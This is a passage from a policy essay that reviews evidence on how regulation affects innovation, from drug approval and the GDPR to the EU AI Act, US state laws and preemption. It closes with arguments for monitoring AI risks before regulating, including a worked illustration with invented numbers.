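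Licensing AI developers above a certain scale, as Sam Altman proposed, would create a threshold like the French one. Developers just below it would have a reason to stop growing or to split their work into smaller models. Frontier companies would be far above it, and the French results suggest that it would affect their plans less.

### Privacy law and investment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts how companies collect and use personal data. It applies to digital products, so it is a closer comparison with AI regulation than drug regulation or works councils are. Meyers and de Streel cite research by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman to support the view that the GDPR made venture capital scarcer in the EU than in the United States. They also cite evidence that the law moved companies from radical to incremental innovation, the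 reverse of the French pattern.

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, considers it too simple to blame the GDPR for Europe's weakness in technology. According to Abiri's summary, she points to shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. These factors can explain why Europe already had less venture capital than America, but they changed too slowly to explain a sudden fall in 2018. The GDPR could have caused such a fall and still account for only a small part of the total gap. Jia, Jin and Wagman studied short-run effects, and investors who held back while they worked out what the law required may have returned later.

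Peltzman's question about lost drugs also applies to software. A privacy law may lead developers to withdraw apps, and the number of people who used those apps is a fairly good measure of the loss. Many apps have hardly any users, so a large number of withdrawals could matter little. Apps that developers never launch are a more serious problem, because nobody knows which of them would have succeeded, and a single popular one could be worth more than thousands of abandoned ones. In both cases, the number of missing apps is a poor measure of the harm.

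European officials also hoped that the GDPR would encourage local firms to develop technology for protecting privacy. Meyers and de Streel report that the United States now leads in that technology, which they attribute largely to risk capital and flexible labour laws. The GDPR may well have increased demand for such products, but much of the benefit went to companies outside Europe.

### Testing under supervision

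In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms test new financial products on real customers under the regulator's supervision. According to figures Abiri cites, the sandbox cut the time to reach the market by 40 per cent compared with the standard procedure, and firms that completed their tests raised 6.6 times as much further investment as firms outside the sandbox.

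The investment figure almost certainly exaggerates the benefit. The regulator chose which firms to admit, and the comparison includes only those that completed testing successfully. Investors would probably have preferred many of these firms anyway. A fairer test would compare firms the regulator admitted with similar firms it admitted a year later, over the period before the second group started.

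The sandbox also made it easier and faster for new financial firms to get the authorisation they already needed to trade. Most AI developers need no permission to release a model, so a sandbox would save them little time unless a government first required approval. It could still offer them advice on unclear laws and a regulator's endorsement to show investors.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

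Aircraft makers must obtain approval for each new design, and their industry has thrived for decades. *Regulation and Innovation*, a November 2025 research review by Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah for the UK's Innovation and Research Caucus, says that safety requirements pushed manufacturers to improve sensors, navigation equipment and air traffic control. The review makes this claim in one sentence, citing a report by the insurer Allianz, so it is weak evidence that regulation caused the improvements. Manufacturers had strong reasons of their own to make flying safer, since passengers avoid airlines that crash. They can also spread the cost of approving each design over hundreds of aircraft.

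Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah also mention that deregulation made airlines more efficient and competitive. In the United States, that reform ended government control over fares and routes but left aircraft approval in place, so an industry can benefit from losing one kind of rule while keeping another.

American nuclear power fared much worse. Plants took much longer to build and cost much more in the 1970s, while regulators were adding safety requirements, some of which applied to plants already under construction. A utility that has to redo finished work pays for it twice, and it pays interest on its loans while the plant earns nothing. But interest rates also rose steeply in those years, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and many plants had their own design, so builders could not learn much from one to the next. These causes reinforced one another, since delays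 cost more when interest rates are high. It is therefore hard to say how much of the increase regulation caused.

The comparison suggests that approval does less damage when the requirements stay fixed while the company is building and when one approval covers many sales. A frontier model easily meets the second condition, because a developer can serve millions of customers with the same model. Whether the requirements stay fixed during development depends on the law.

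### Where the reviews agree

Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, like Meyers and de Streel, find no general effect of regulation on innovation. Both reviews report that environmental rules have often led to new green technology, but that results in digital markets have been less favourable. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah cite several studies of telecommunications in which stricter rules reduced innovation or lighter ones increased it. Their main digital exception is information security, where legal requirements created demand for new products. Legal requirements could also create demand for tools that test or monitor AI, though this would not make the models themselves more capable.

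The two reviews also agree that rules tend to burden small firms more than large ones. In one study of British and American drug companies between 1960 and 1980, regulation made research at small firms less productive, while large firms benefited from weaker competition. Meyers and de Streel report that much of the research critical of the GDPR reaches a similar conclusion about digital companies.

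Even the findings on medicines vary in Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah's review. Drug regulation raised costs and delayed products in some studies, but stricter rules in Sweden were associated with more patents and higher productivity in the short term, and a faster approval process in China increased innovation. Some of these results are compatible, because a country can have demanding standards and a quick regulator. Others differ because a patent is easier to produce than a successful drug. Counting the studies for and against regulation would reveal little. The review also finds that researchers have mostly examined one type of rule in one established industry, and have rarely studied emerging industries.

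### How far the comparison with AI holds

The 1962 law seems to have doubled the cost of developing a drug, and one industry estimate put the rise in cost per new drug between 1962 and 1972 at almost tenfold. Proving that a drug works means giving it to patients and waiting, whereas engineers can run many of the tests on a frontier model at once, in days or weeks. Much of the model's cost comes from the computing power to train it, which the developer has to buy whether or not the law requires tests. A testing requirement is therefore unlikely to double the cost of a frontier model. The exception would be a law that required evidence of effects on users over months or years, because more computing power would not shorten the wait.

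Delay would hurt an AI developer more than a drug company. A drug company that waits two years for approval usually still has a patent when it starts to sell, but AI developers have little comparable protection. Abiri notes that on one popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. A review as long as the FDA's 27 months would have outlasted that lead, and the model would have been obsolete when it reached the public. Mulligan lists people's use of remedies outside the FDA's control among the harms of slow vaccine approval. People who could not get an approved model might similarly turn to a foreign or freely downloadable one.

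The drug figures also suggest that approval suppresses small changes most. After 1962, the number of new chemical entities fell by 61 per cent, combinations and copies of existing drugs by 68 per cent, and new dosage forms, such as a tablet version of a liquid, by 75 per cent. Many of the lost products probably had little value, but in software many small changes can add up to a large improvement. A law that let developers release minor updates without a new review, once their testing procedure had been approved, would avoid much of this loss.

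The studies of devices, French labour law and the GDPR mainly show effects on small firms, so they suggest more strongly that requiring approval would reduce the number of new AI companies than that it would slow the few large companies at the frontier. The drug studies give more reason to worry about those large companies, because the cost per new drug rose across the whole American industry, including its largest firms.

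The studies are least useful on harm to people other than the customer. Peltzman's case against the 1962 law depends on buyers learning from experience. Someone who wastes money on a useless drug can stop buying it, and its maker loses sales. Rogers's results on medical devices depend partly on patients being able to sue. Neither safeguard works well against an AI model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon. The victims may never have been customers of the developer, and it would lose no sales until after the attack. The damages could also be far more than any company could pay.

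## What do studies of AI laws in Europe and the United States show?

Governments have passed few laws specifically about AI, and researchers have had little time to study them. The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious, but its most demanding rules do not apply yet. Much of the research cited on AI regulation is really about privacy law, or about what companies said they would do.

### The AI Act and its postponement

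The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The law sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Before companies can sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, they must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The law adds no new rules for most other systems.

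A separate chapter of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers do not need official approval before releasing a model. The Act therefore controls high-risk systems in advance, but for frontier models it mainly requires disclosure and testing.

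The rules take effect in stages. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the current dates, which have changed for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | none | December 2026 |
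| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The new dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that EU governments approved on 29 June 2026. It also gave national authorities another year to open regulatory sandboxes. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, under the Omnibus the Act does not apply directly to machinery, and the Commission can limit the Act's overlaps with older product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices.

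The delay happened mainly because the EU had not finished its own preparations. A company that follows an official technical standard can presume that it complies with the Act, but without standards it has to work out for itself what the law's general terms require. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law.

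The postponement created uncertainty. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, but it didn't enter into force until 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For eight months, companies had to decide whether to pay to meet a deadline that would probably move. Those that prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to and may be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

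The Omnibus did little for frontier developers because it did not change the dates for general-purpose models. It did not satisfy critics of the high-risk rules either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

### What compliance costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system of certain high-risk types. The older estimate, that compliance could make up 17 per cent of a system's cost, is fairly close. It comes to about €29,000, assuming a system that costs about €170,000 and a developer that was not already doing any of the required work. A developer that already documents its data and tests its software carefully would pay less.

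The estimate of up to €400,000 is much higher because it includes setting up a company-wide quality-management system. A firm does that once and can use the system for all its products.

The burden of compliance also depends on how many customers share the cost. At €32,000 per system, roughly the middle of the Commission's range, compliance adds €3.20 per customer for a product with 10,000 customers and €3,200 for a product with ten. The high-risk rules are therefore most likely to discourage specialised software for small markets. None of these estimates covers the duties on general-purpose models, so they don't measure the cost to frontier developers.

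Estimates of what Europe would save by loosening the rules are also uncertain. The Commission forecast that its proposals would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to the trade publication Capacity, but that figure covers a larger package that also changes data and cybersecurity law. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and notes that the Commission did not fully assess the effects of its proposals. Some savings may only shift costs to others. For example, if a developer tests its software less, a hospital that buys it may have to test it more.

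### Did Europeans file fewer AI patents?

Tomić and Dragičević have made the most thorough attempt so far to test whether EU rules suppress innovation. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, about 102,000 of them for core AI techniques such as neural networks. They compared average annual AI applications in 2016–20 with the number in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. Applications from the EU rose by 98 per cent, against 79 per cent for the United States and 102 per cent for the rest of the world.

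European AI patenting grew faster than American patenting. But these figures cannot show the effect of the AI Act, because the Act was only a proposal in 2021 and many of that year's applications must have described research from before the proposal.

The method would have shown large increases even if growth rates had not changed in 2021. If applications from the EU had grown by a steady 28 per cent a year since 2016, and American ones by 23 per cent, the number in 2021 would have been 97 per cent above the 2016–20 average for the EU and 78 per cent above it for the United States. Tomić and Dragičević found almost exactly these increases. Europe's apparent lead after the proposal may therefore continue an earlier trend.

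A second test, called synthetic control, is designed to deal with this problem. It combines data from other countries into an imaginary EU whose record before the law closely matches the real EU's, then compares the two afterwards. For AI patents, the best match was about half United States, with Britain, South Korea and Switzerland making up the rest. After the law was proposed, the real EU did slightly better than the imaginary one.

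To see whether such a gap could arise by chance, Tomić and Dragičević repeated the calculation for eleven other countries, as if each had proposed the law. The EU came seventh out of 12, so its result was not unusual. The test is also weak. Even if the EU had come last, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in 12, or 8 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent limit that researchers usually use. For the AI Act, the test uses only one year of data after the proposal.

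### The 2 per cent figure

The best-known finding in the LSE paper is that strict regulation explains only about 2 per cent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. This estimate comes from a separate analysis of 33 countries from 2005 to 2023.

| Factor | Share of the gap it explains |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Mix of industries | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
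| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the factors overlap. The uncertainty range for regulation is −4 to almost 10 per cent, so the data are consistent with no effect or a modest one.

The figure is based on a general index of how strictly countries regulate their product markets, not on AI laws, and all of the data come from before the EU adopted the AI Act. The analysis may also understate the effect of regulation because it treats the other factors as separate from it. If privacy law made investors less willing to fund European software companies, as research by Jia, Jin and Wagman suggests, some of the damage would appear in the table under venture capital or the mix of industries.

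Subsidies make it even harder to isolate the effect of the AI Act. While the EU was preparing the law, it created a €43 billion programme for computer chips and spent heavily on digital research. Spending and regulation rose so closely together that Tomić and Dragičević could not separate their effects, and they present their result as the effect of the whole package. A government that copied the rules without the spending might see a different result.

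Patents are also a poor measure of progress at the frontier. Companies often keep their best training methods secret, and a model can become much more capable without any new patents. Tomić and Dragičević therefore also looked at research spending. Around the time of the proposal, it rose from 2.13 to 2.22 per cent of GDP in the EU and from 3.21 to 3.55 per cent in the United States. The gap had been widening since 2005 and did not widen faster after any of the EU laws they studied.

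The study also tested the claim that European talent leaves for America. In 2022, EU companies applied for about 98 AI patents by inventors living in the United States, while American companies applied for about 77 by inventors living in the EU. This is weak evidence against a brain drain, because a French engineer who has moved to California counts as an inventor living in the United States.

The paper refutes the claim that EU regulation made European AI research collapse. Its results cannot show whether the AI Act has slowed that research a little, or will slow it once the high-risk rules apply.

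### The claim that strict rules cut AI innovation by over 10 per cent

Peter Leroe-Munoz of the Bay Area Council, a California business association, reached the opposite conclusion about Europe. In *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, he warns policymakers worldwide that AI innovation fell by more than 10 per cent under the GDPR.

In *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) counted about 560,000 AI patents at the US patent office from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019, and compared EU countries with countries that had weaker privacy laws. After 2011, EU countries produced 10.8 per cent fewer AI patents a year than they would have if the earlier difference between the groups had stayed the same. This is a relative decline, so the number of European patents could have risen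 throughout.

Yoon and colleagues count the years from 2011 as "after" the GDPR, although it did not apply until May 2018. They chose 2011 because they regard it as the year the EU announced the law, and they expected inventors to react to the announcement. Seven of their nine "after" years therefore came before the GDPR applied, and they had less than two years of data from when it did. Leroe-Munoz introduces the result by saying that the law took effect in 2018, which suggests that the researchers had measured seven years under the GDPR.

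The choice of 2011 also makes another explanation hard to rule out. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the boom in deep learning, the approach behind today's AI. Countries with large internet companies, above all the United States and China, were best placed to benefit. If they pulled ahead for that reason, Europe would have fallen behind even without a privacy law.

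Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence against this. The two groups of countries followed similar trends before 2011, and the result held when they left out countries with very large populations or numbers of patents. It also held when they counted AI companies or scientific publications instead of patents, and when they used 2016 or 2018 as the starting date. These checks make the finding more credible, but similar trends before 2011 cannot show that the deep-learning boom affected both groups equally.

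The size of the effect also needs a small correction. The statistical model uses logarithms, so a coefficient of −0.108 means a fall of 10.2 per cent, not 10.8. The same mistake causes a much larger error elsewhere in the paper, which concludes that the GDPR cut AI patents by about 103 per cent in countries whose cultures rank low on "indulgence". A fall of more than 100 per cent is impossible. The correct conversion gives a fall of about 64 per cent, and that is for an extreme case at the very bottom of the scale.

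Other studies of the GDPR have conflicting results. *Data-Biased Innovation*, a study from the Oxford Martin School, finds that the law appears to have reduced AI patenting in the EU and strengthened established firms. It also finds that companies with more exposure to European markets turned towards AI methods that need less data. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Rydfors (2025), compares Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and finds no significant effect. But because it covers only three EU countries, it could easily have missed an effect of 10 per cent.

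Tomić and Dragičević treat the GDPR as their clearest test, since the EU did not subsidise privacy technology on a similar scale. Patents in that field grew by 23 per cent in the EU and 47 per cent in the United States. When they kept only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, a common sign of quality, growth was 71 per cent in the EU and 44 per cent in the United States. But this filter may favour Europe, because it counts work between a French and a German company as international but not work between a Californian and a Texan one. A rise in cooperation between neighbouring European countries would therefore look like a rise in quality.

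The GDPR may well have reduced AI patenting in Europe by a moderate amount. But its effect is a poor guide to what a law on testing frontier models would do, because the GDPR regulates personal data and a testing law need not restrict the data that developers train on.

### Products that reached Europe late

Delayed product launches are more visible evidence that European rules slow AI. In a 2025 Cato Institute paper, *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, Joshua Levine wrote that the AI Act was already discouraging leading developers from launching products in Europe. But the best-known delays mostly involved other laws.

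| Product | Law | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | GDPR | Four weeks offline in April 2023 | OpenAI added privacy information and age checks |
| Google's Bard | GDPR | Two months after the wide launch of May 2023 | Google launched it in the EU in July 2023 |
| Meta's AI assistant | GDPR | About 18 months after its US debut | Meta launched a text-only version in March 2025 |
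| Meta's Llama models that process images | Mainly GDPR | No fixed length | Meta's licence of September 2024 excluded EU companies |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Digital Markets Act | Five months after the US launch | Apple launched it in the EU in spring 2025 |

The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, requires Apple to make some features of its phones work with other companies' products. Apple argued that this could endanger users' privacy and security. The other cases concerned personal data. Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises many American companies in Europe, questioned Google about Bard and asked Meta not to train its models on Europeans' public posts.

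The AI Act could not have directly blocked most of these launches, because its first rules did not apply until February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Companies may have worried about the Act in advance, but repealing it would not have removed the obstacles they named at the time.

Companies may also have reasons for a delay other than the ones they give. Apple was in dispute with the Commission over the Digital Markets Act, and withholding a popular feature put pressure on regulators. Part of the delay may have been due to language support, since the European launch coincided with the addition of French, German and other languages. However, Apple had released the same features on Macs in the EU months earlier, which fits its explanation, because the disputed rules covered the iPhone but not the Mac.

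Meta's case shows the effect of uncertainty. Britain kept a privacy law almost identical to the GDPR after leaving the EU, yet Meta planned to offer its new models there. The company said the problem in the EU was unpredictable regulators. If so, a clear answer from the Irish regulator might have helped Meta more than a weaker law.

These are mostly release delays, which slowed adoption in Europe but are not evidence of slower progress at the frontier. Meta's exclusion of EU companies may have been the most harmful because it affected firms that wanted to build products on its models, though these firms could use other developers' models.

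### What American managers said they would do

An experiment in the United States avoids some of the problems with comparing countries. In August 2019, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,245 American managers for *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, all at health care, transport or retail companies with at least 50 employees. Each manager read one of several short texts, assigned at random. The control group read about the promise of AI. Others read about a proposed federal law on algorithms, plans by the agency that regulates their industry, existing laws that already covered AI, or California's new privacy law. The managers then said in how many business processes they would adopt AI in the following year.

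Managers planned to use AI in 3.4 processes on average. Those who had read about the proposed federal law planned to use it in about 0.55 fewer processes than the control group, a reduction of roughly 16 per cent. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about one process.

Managers who had read about existing laws cut their plans by slightly more, 0.62 processes. The text they read described no new rule and only reminded them that their companies could already be liable if AI caused an accident or discriminated against job applicants. The experiment may therefore have measured what happens when managers start to think about legal risk, rather than the effect of a stricter law. Publicity about a new law would probably have a similar effect at first, but managers might adjust once they knew what the law required.

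Another problem is that managers in the control group read that the potential of AI was "vast" and that most organisations still had a long way to go to realise it, while the other groups read about regulation instead. That encouragement may explain some of the difference between the groups. A text of the same length on a neutral subject would have made a better comparison.

Reading about regulation did not clearly change how much managers planned to spend on AI or the share they would give to research, but it did change how they would spend the rest. Managers who read about the federal law planned to give about 3 percentage points more of the budget to planning an AI strategy and about 2 points less to training staff. They also attached more importance to safety. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' own account of the study, reports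 that the trade-off between ethical concerns and adoption was stronger in smaller firms. The trade-off did not appear among managers in the car and transport industry, who had read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to self-driving cars.

The researchers acknowledge that they measured intentions, not behaviour. The survey also predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and its text about the federal law said the law would probably take effect in 2020, which it did not. A manager whose competitors all use AI today may react quite differently. The experiment is good evidence that the prospect of regulation can make businesses more cautious about adopting AI, but it is barely relevant to companies that develop frontier models.

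### Fifty sets of rules or one

In the United States, 84 per cent of 300 business leaders surveyed expected changes in AI policy to affect their operations, up from 42 per cent a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Policy Concerns Leapfrog DEI Worries in Survey of Executives* (2026). Much of the lawmaking is in the states, and the main dispute is whether the differences between state laws do more damage than the laws themselves.

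Levine argues that a patchwork of state laws is harmful. Customers in every state use a model made in one of them, so one state's experiment with regulation affects the others. Large states have the most influence, because developers design their products to comply with California's laws and smaller states get the same products whether they want them or not. Levine adds that states often lack the technical staff to enforce such laws well. In his view, the greatest harm is that some products are never released, and nobody can count how many.

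Levine doesn't estimate what the patchwork of state laws costs, and his count of bills exaggerates the burden. State legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, but fewer than 100 became law, and many of those set up studies or banned sexual deepfakes. He named only Colorado and Utah as having laws at the time that regulated AI models more generally, and he praised Utah's for offering companies relief from other rules.

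Levine's evidence from Europe also fits his argument poorly. He points out that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology companies are American and only three are European, and largely blames EU regulation. But the AI Act and the GDPR each set common rules for 27 countries, so if they held Europe back, it was because they were strict, not because they differed from place to place. The LSE paper better supports his worry about a patchwork, since it finds that divided capital markets explain far more of Europe's lag than strict regulation does.

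The cost of complying with different state laws depends on how they differ. If California requires a developer to publish a safety policy and another state requires the same policy plus an annual test, the developer can satisfy both by following the stricter law, and the second law adds very little cost. But if one state requires a company to keep records of users' conversations and another requires it to delete them, the company needs two versions of its product. Conflicts like this are the real argument for a national rule, so a list of them would be more useful than a count of bills.

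Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, writing for Brookings, blame uncertainty more than regulation and find the evidence on regulation mixed. In one study of 61 countries, companies heavily exposed to EU markets lost about 8 per cent of their profits and 2 per cent of their sales after the GDPR. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT companies had no significant decline. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen also warn that researchers can observe only the start-ups that survive, and that most start-ups fail for reasons such as weak demand or lack of money.

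The two positions are closer than they look. Fifty legislatures that may each change the law at any time create uncertainty, and Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen recommend stable national laws. They object to the attempt to remove state laws by executive order because it also creates uncertainty.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, proposes a three-year preemption, during which federal law would override state laws. Preemption determines which government makes the rules, not whether those rules control AI in advance, and the federal rules could be stricter or looser than the state laws they replace.

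A three-year preemption of state laws would help short projects more than long ones. Suppose a company needs two years to build a product and expects to sell it for five. The preemption would cover development and only the first year of sales. For the other four years, the company would have to guess whether Congress would extend the preemption, pass a lasting national law or let states regulate again. As the preemption neared its end, companies would have reason to postpone investment, as they do before any important vote. The bill would reduce uncertainty much more if Congress used the three years to agree on permanent rules.

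Preemption would also remove a source of evidence. Supporters of state lawmaking call the states "laboratories of democracy", and differences between state laws would let researchers compare similar companies under different rules. Under a single national law, American researchers would have the same problem as researchers studying the AI Act, who have to compare Europe with countries that differ from it in many other ways.

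### Did frontier progress slow after state laws took effect?

California's reporting duties for frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and frontier models continued to improve quickly during the year. People would have noticed if the law had caused a dramatic slowdown, so this is useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, but we can learn little from it about smaller effects.

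A moderate effect would be almost impossible to detect. If a law slowed a developer's progress by 5 per cent, a model that would have taken 12 months would take about 12 months and 19 days. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so a 19-day delay would be hard to distinguish from delays with other causes. Developers were also buying more computing power and using AI to speed up their own research, which could accelerate progress overall even if a law was slowing it.

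Researchers also lack a good comparison group. Most leading American developers are based in California, and the others sell there, so the law affects nearly all of them. Chinese developers differ in too many other ways, including their access to chips. The federal restrictions of June 2026 complicate any comparison of the months before and after the state law.

A law that mainly requires reports is also unlikely to slow frontier AI development much. If a developer hired 20 people at $500,000 a year each to write the reports, it would spend $10 million a year, or 1 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Therefore, if development does not visibly slow under such a law, that is no evidence that licensing would be harmless.

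Developers' records would provide a better test. If a company disclosed when it finished training each model, when it completed the tests the law required and when it released the model, researchers could measure how long compliance delayed the release. They could also see whether engineers had started on the next model in the meantime, which would show whether the law delayed development or only the release.

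## What is the argument for monitoring first?

The argument for monitoring first has five premises.

1. Nobody yet knows which AI risks are serious.
2. Rules written now are likely to target the wrong thing.
3. Delaying AI means giving up some of its benefits.
4. Governments will know more about the risks later.
5. They will still have time to act on what they learn.

Few people dispute that it is uncertain how dangerous future AI systems will be. Bullock (2026) thinks they may be mostly harmless, because companies have reasons to make them safe, or they may be able to cause human extinction. Bullock also thinks only ideologues claim to be certain.

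Early rules can miss their target. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Winter and Bullock argue that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill would have missed this serious competitor but still covered the most expensive American models, so "obsolete" is a little strong.

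Delay can also lead to deaths. Winter and Bullock think air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who would have lived longer if regulation had not made nuclear power too expensive. Their estimate depends on how much of the expense regulation caused, which is hard to establish.

The argument depends most on the premise that there will be time to act. Even if the other four premises were true, waiting could be disastrous if the first clear sign of danger were the disaster itself. The only defence of waiting would then be that early rules would not have worked either. Better information also may not help if institutions misread it. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade. It repeatedly predicted that growth would level off, while the industry kept expanding by about 25 per cent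 a year.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a type of AI is dangerous, and that it would do 100 units of harm if it were. If the government does nothing, the expected harm is 10 units. If it controls the technology now, it prevents all the harm but gives up benefits worth 5 units. If it monitors instead, it spends 0.5 units, and gives up the 5 units of benefits only if it detects the danger and imposes control. Control at that point prevents only part of the harm.

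If officials detect a real danger with probability *d* and then avert a share *a* of the harm, the expected cost of monitoring is

0.5 + 0.1 × [*d* × (5 + 100 × (1 − *a*)) + (1 − *d*) × 100].

| Expected cost | Good monitoring (detects 90%, averts 90%) | Weak monitoring (detects 60%, averts 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Control now | 5 | 5 |
| Monitor first | 2.85 | 7.8 |

Good monitoring is better than early control because the government has to impose controls only in the few cases where it finds danger. If monitoring is weak, early control is the better choice, although weak monitoring is better than doing nothing.

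Monitoring has to be fairly good to beat early control. Even if officials always detected the danger, they would have to avert at least 60 per cent of the harm to match early control. If they averted all of it, they would have to detect the danger at least 58 per cent of the time. If the two rates were equal, each would have to be about 77 per cent.

Changing the other assumptions can reverse the result.

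- Larger harm favours early control. If the danger would cost 213 instead of 100, even good monitoring is no better than control now. If it would cost 1,000, good monitoring costs almost 20, against 5 for early control.
- Badly aimed rules favour monitoring. If early control prevented only half the harm, its expected cost would be 10, the same as doing nothing, and even weak monitoring would beat it.
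- False alarms make monitoring more expensive. If officials wrongly imposed control in a fifth of the cases where there was no danger, the cost of good monitoring would rise from 2.85 to 3.75.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about a few quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how much of the danger early rules would prevent. Two people who differ only on that estimate can recommend opposite policies.

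### Option value

With good monitoring, the government in the illustration gains 2.15 by keeping its choice open instead of imposing control at once. This gain is an option value, like the one that leads a firm to postpone building a factory.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied the idea to public decisions about nature. Suppose a company wants to build on a wilderness, and people will later learn more about how much the wilderness is worth. If it is preserved now, the company can still build there later, but a wilderness that has been built on cannot be restored. Preserving it therefore has value beyond the benefits that people currently expect from it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls this "quasi-option value" and notes that it arises only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible decision and an opportunity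 to learn.

In Arrow and Fisher's example the company has to wait, so their reasoning does not automatically favour governments that put off regulation. Option value supports whichever choice is easier to undo, and both regulating and waiting can have irreversible effects. Companies cannot recover what they spend on complying with a law that proves unnecessary, and legislators may never repeal it. But some harm from AI is permanent too, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back.

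Winter and Bullock think regulation is harder to undo than people expect, partly because the US Congress passes so few laws (only 27 bills became law in 2023). An expiry date could solve part of this problem. Suppose that control costs 1 in its first year and 4 after that, prevents all harm while in force, and lapses after a year unless officials have detected danger. With good monitoring, the expected cost of this temporary law is 2.86, almost the same as monitoring alone. With weak monitoring, it is 5.74, well below the 7.8 for monitoring alone. So if laws reliably expired, there would be much less to gain by waiting to pass them. Companies would still not know whether the legislature would renew the law.

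### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer wants governments to do the least while they wait. In his Technology Liberation Front essay, he argues that the law should allow an innovation until someone proves it harmful. His main reason is that people learn by making mistakes. Engineers discover many faults only when customers use a product, so a law that prevents experiments also prevents the discoveries that would make the product safer. He adds that precautionary rules can restrict AI over problems that never develop and still miss harms that nobody foresaw.

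Thierer would deal with harm by supplementing existing law with "soft law", such as voluntary standards that industry and government agree on. Thierer's *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* also proposes a pause in new rules. In June 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

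Learning from mistakes works well when they are small, frequent and easy to correct. If a shop's chatbot quotes the wrong price, the shop loses some money and fixes the chatbot. But permissionless innovation does not require anyone to look for danger before it causes harm, so for a sudden catastrophe it is closer to "do nothing" than to "monitor first". Thierer's exception for catastrophic or irreversible harm does not solve this, because somebody has to find out whether a new model falls under the exception, and a government that waits for lawsuits cannot find out in time.

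Existing law may also permit a dangerous release. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in software. Releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have been legal, but it might have done significant damage. The company responsible might have had to pay compensation, though Winter and Bullock doubt that current liability law gives developers enough reason to be careful.

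### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock agree with Thierer that heavy regulation would be premature, but they want governments to prepare for it, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They make four assumptions in their April 2026 essay.

- There is a real possibility that developers will build "transformative" AI within ten years. By this they mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
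- It is profoundly uncertain what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, and how society should manage it.
- A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until transformative AI exists.

They suspect that many supporters of permissionless innovation tacitly reject the first assumption. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary commercial technology has little reason to want a large public agency to monitor it.

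Winter and Bullock recommend measures in seven main areas.

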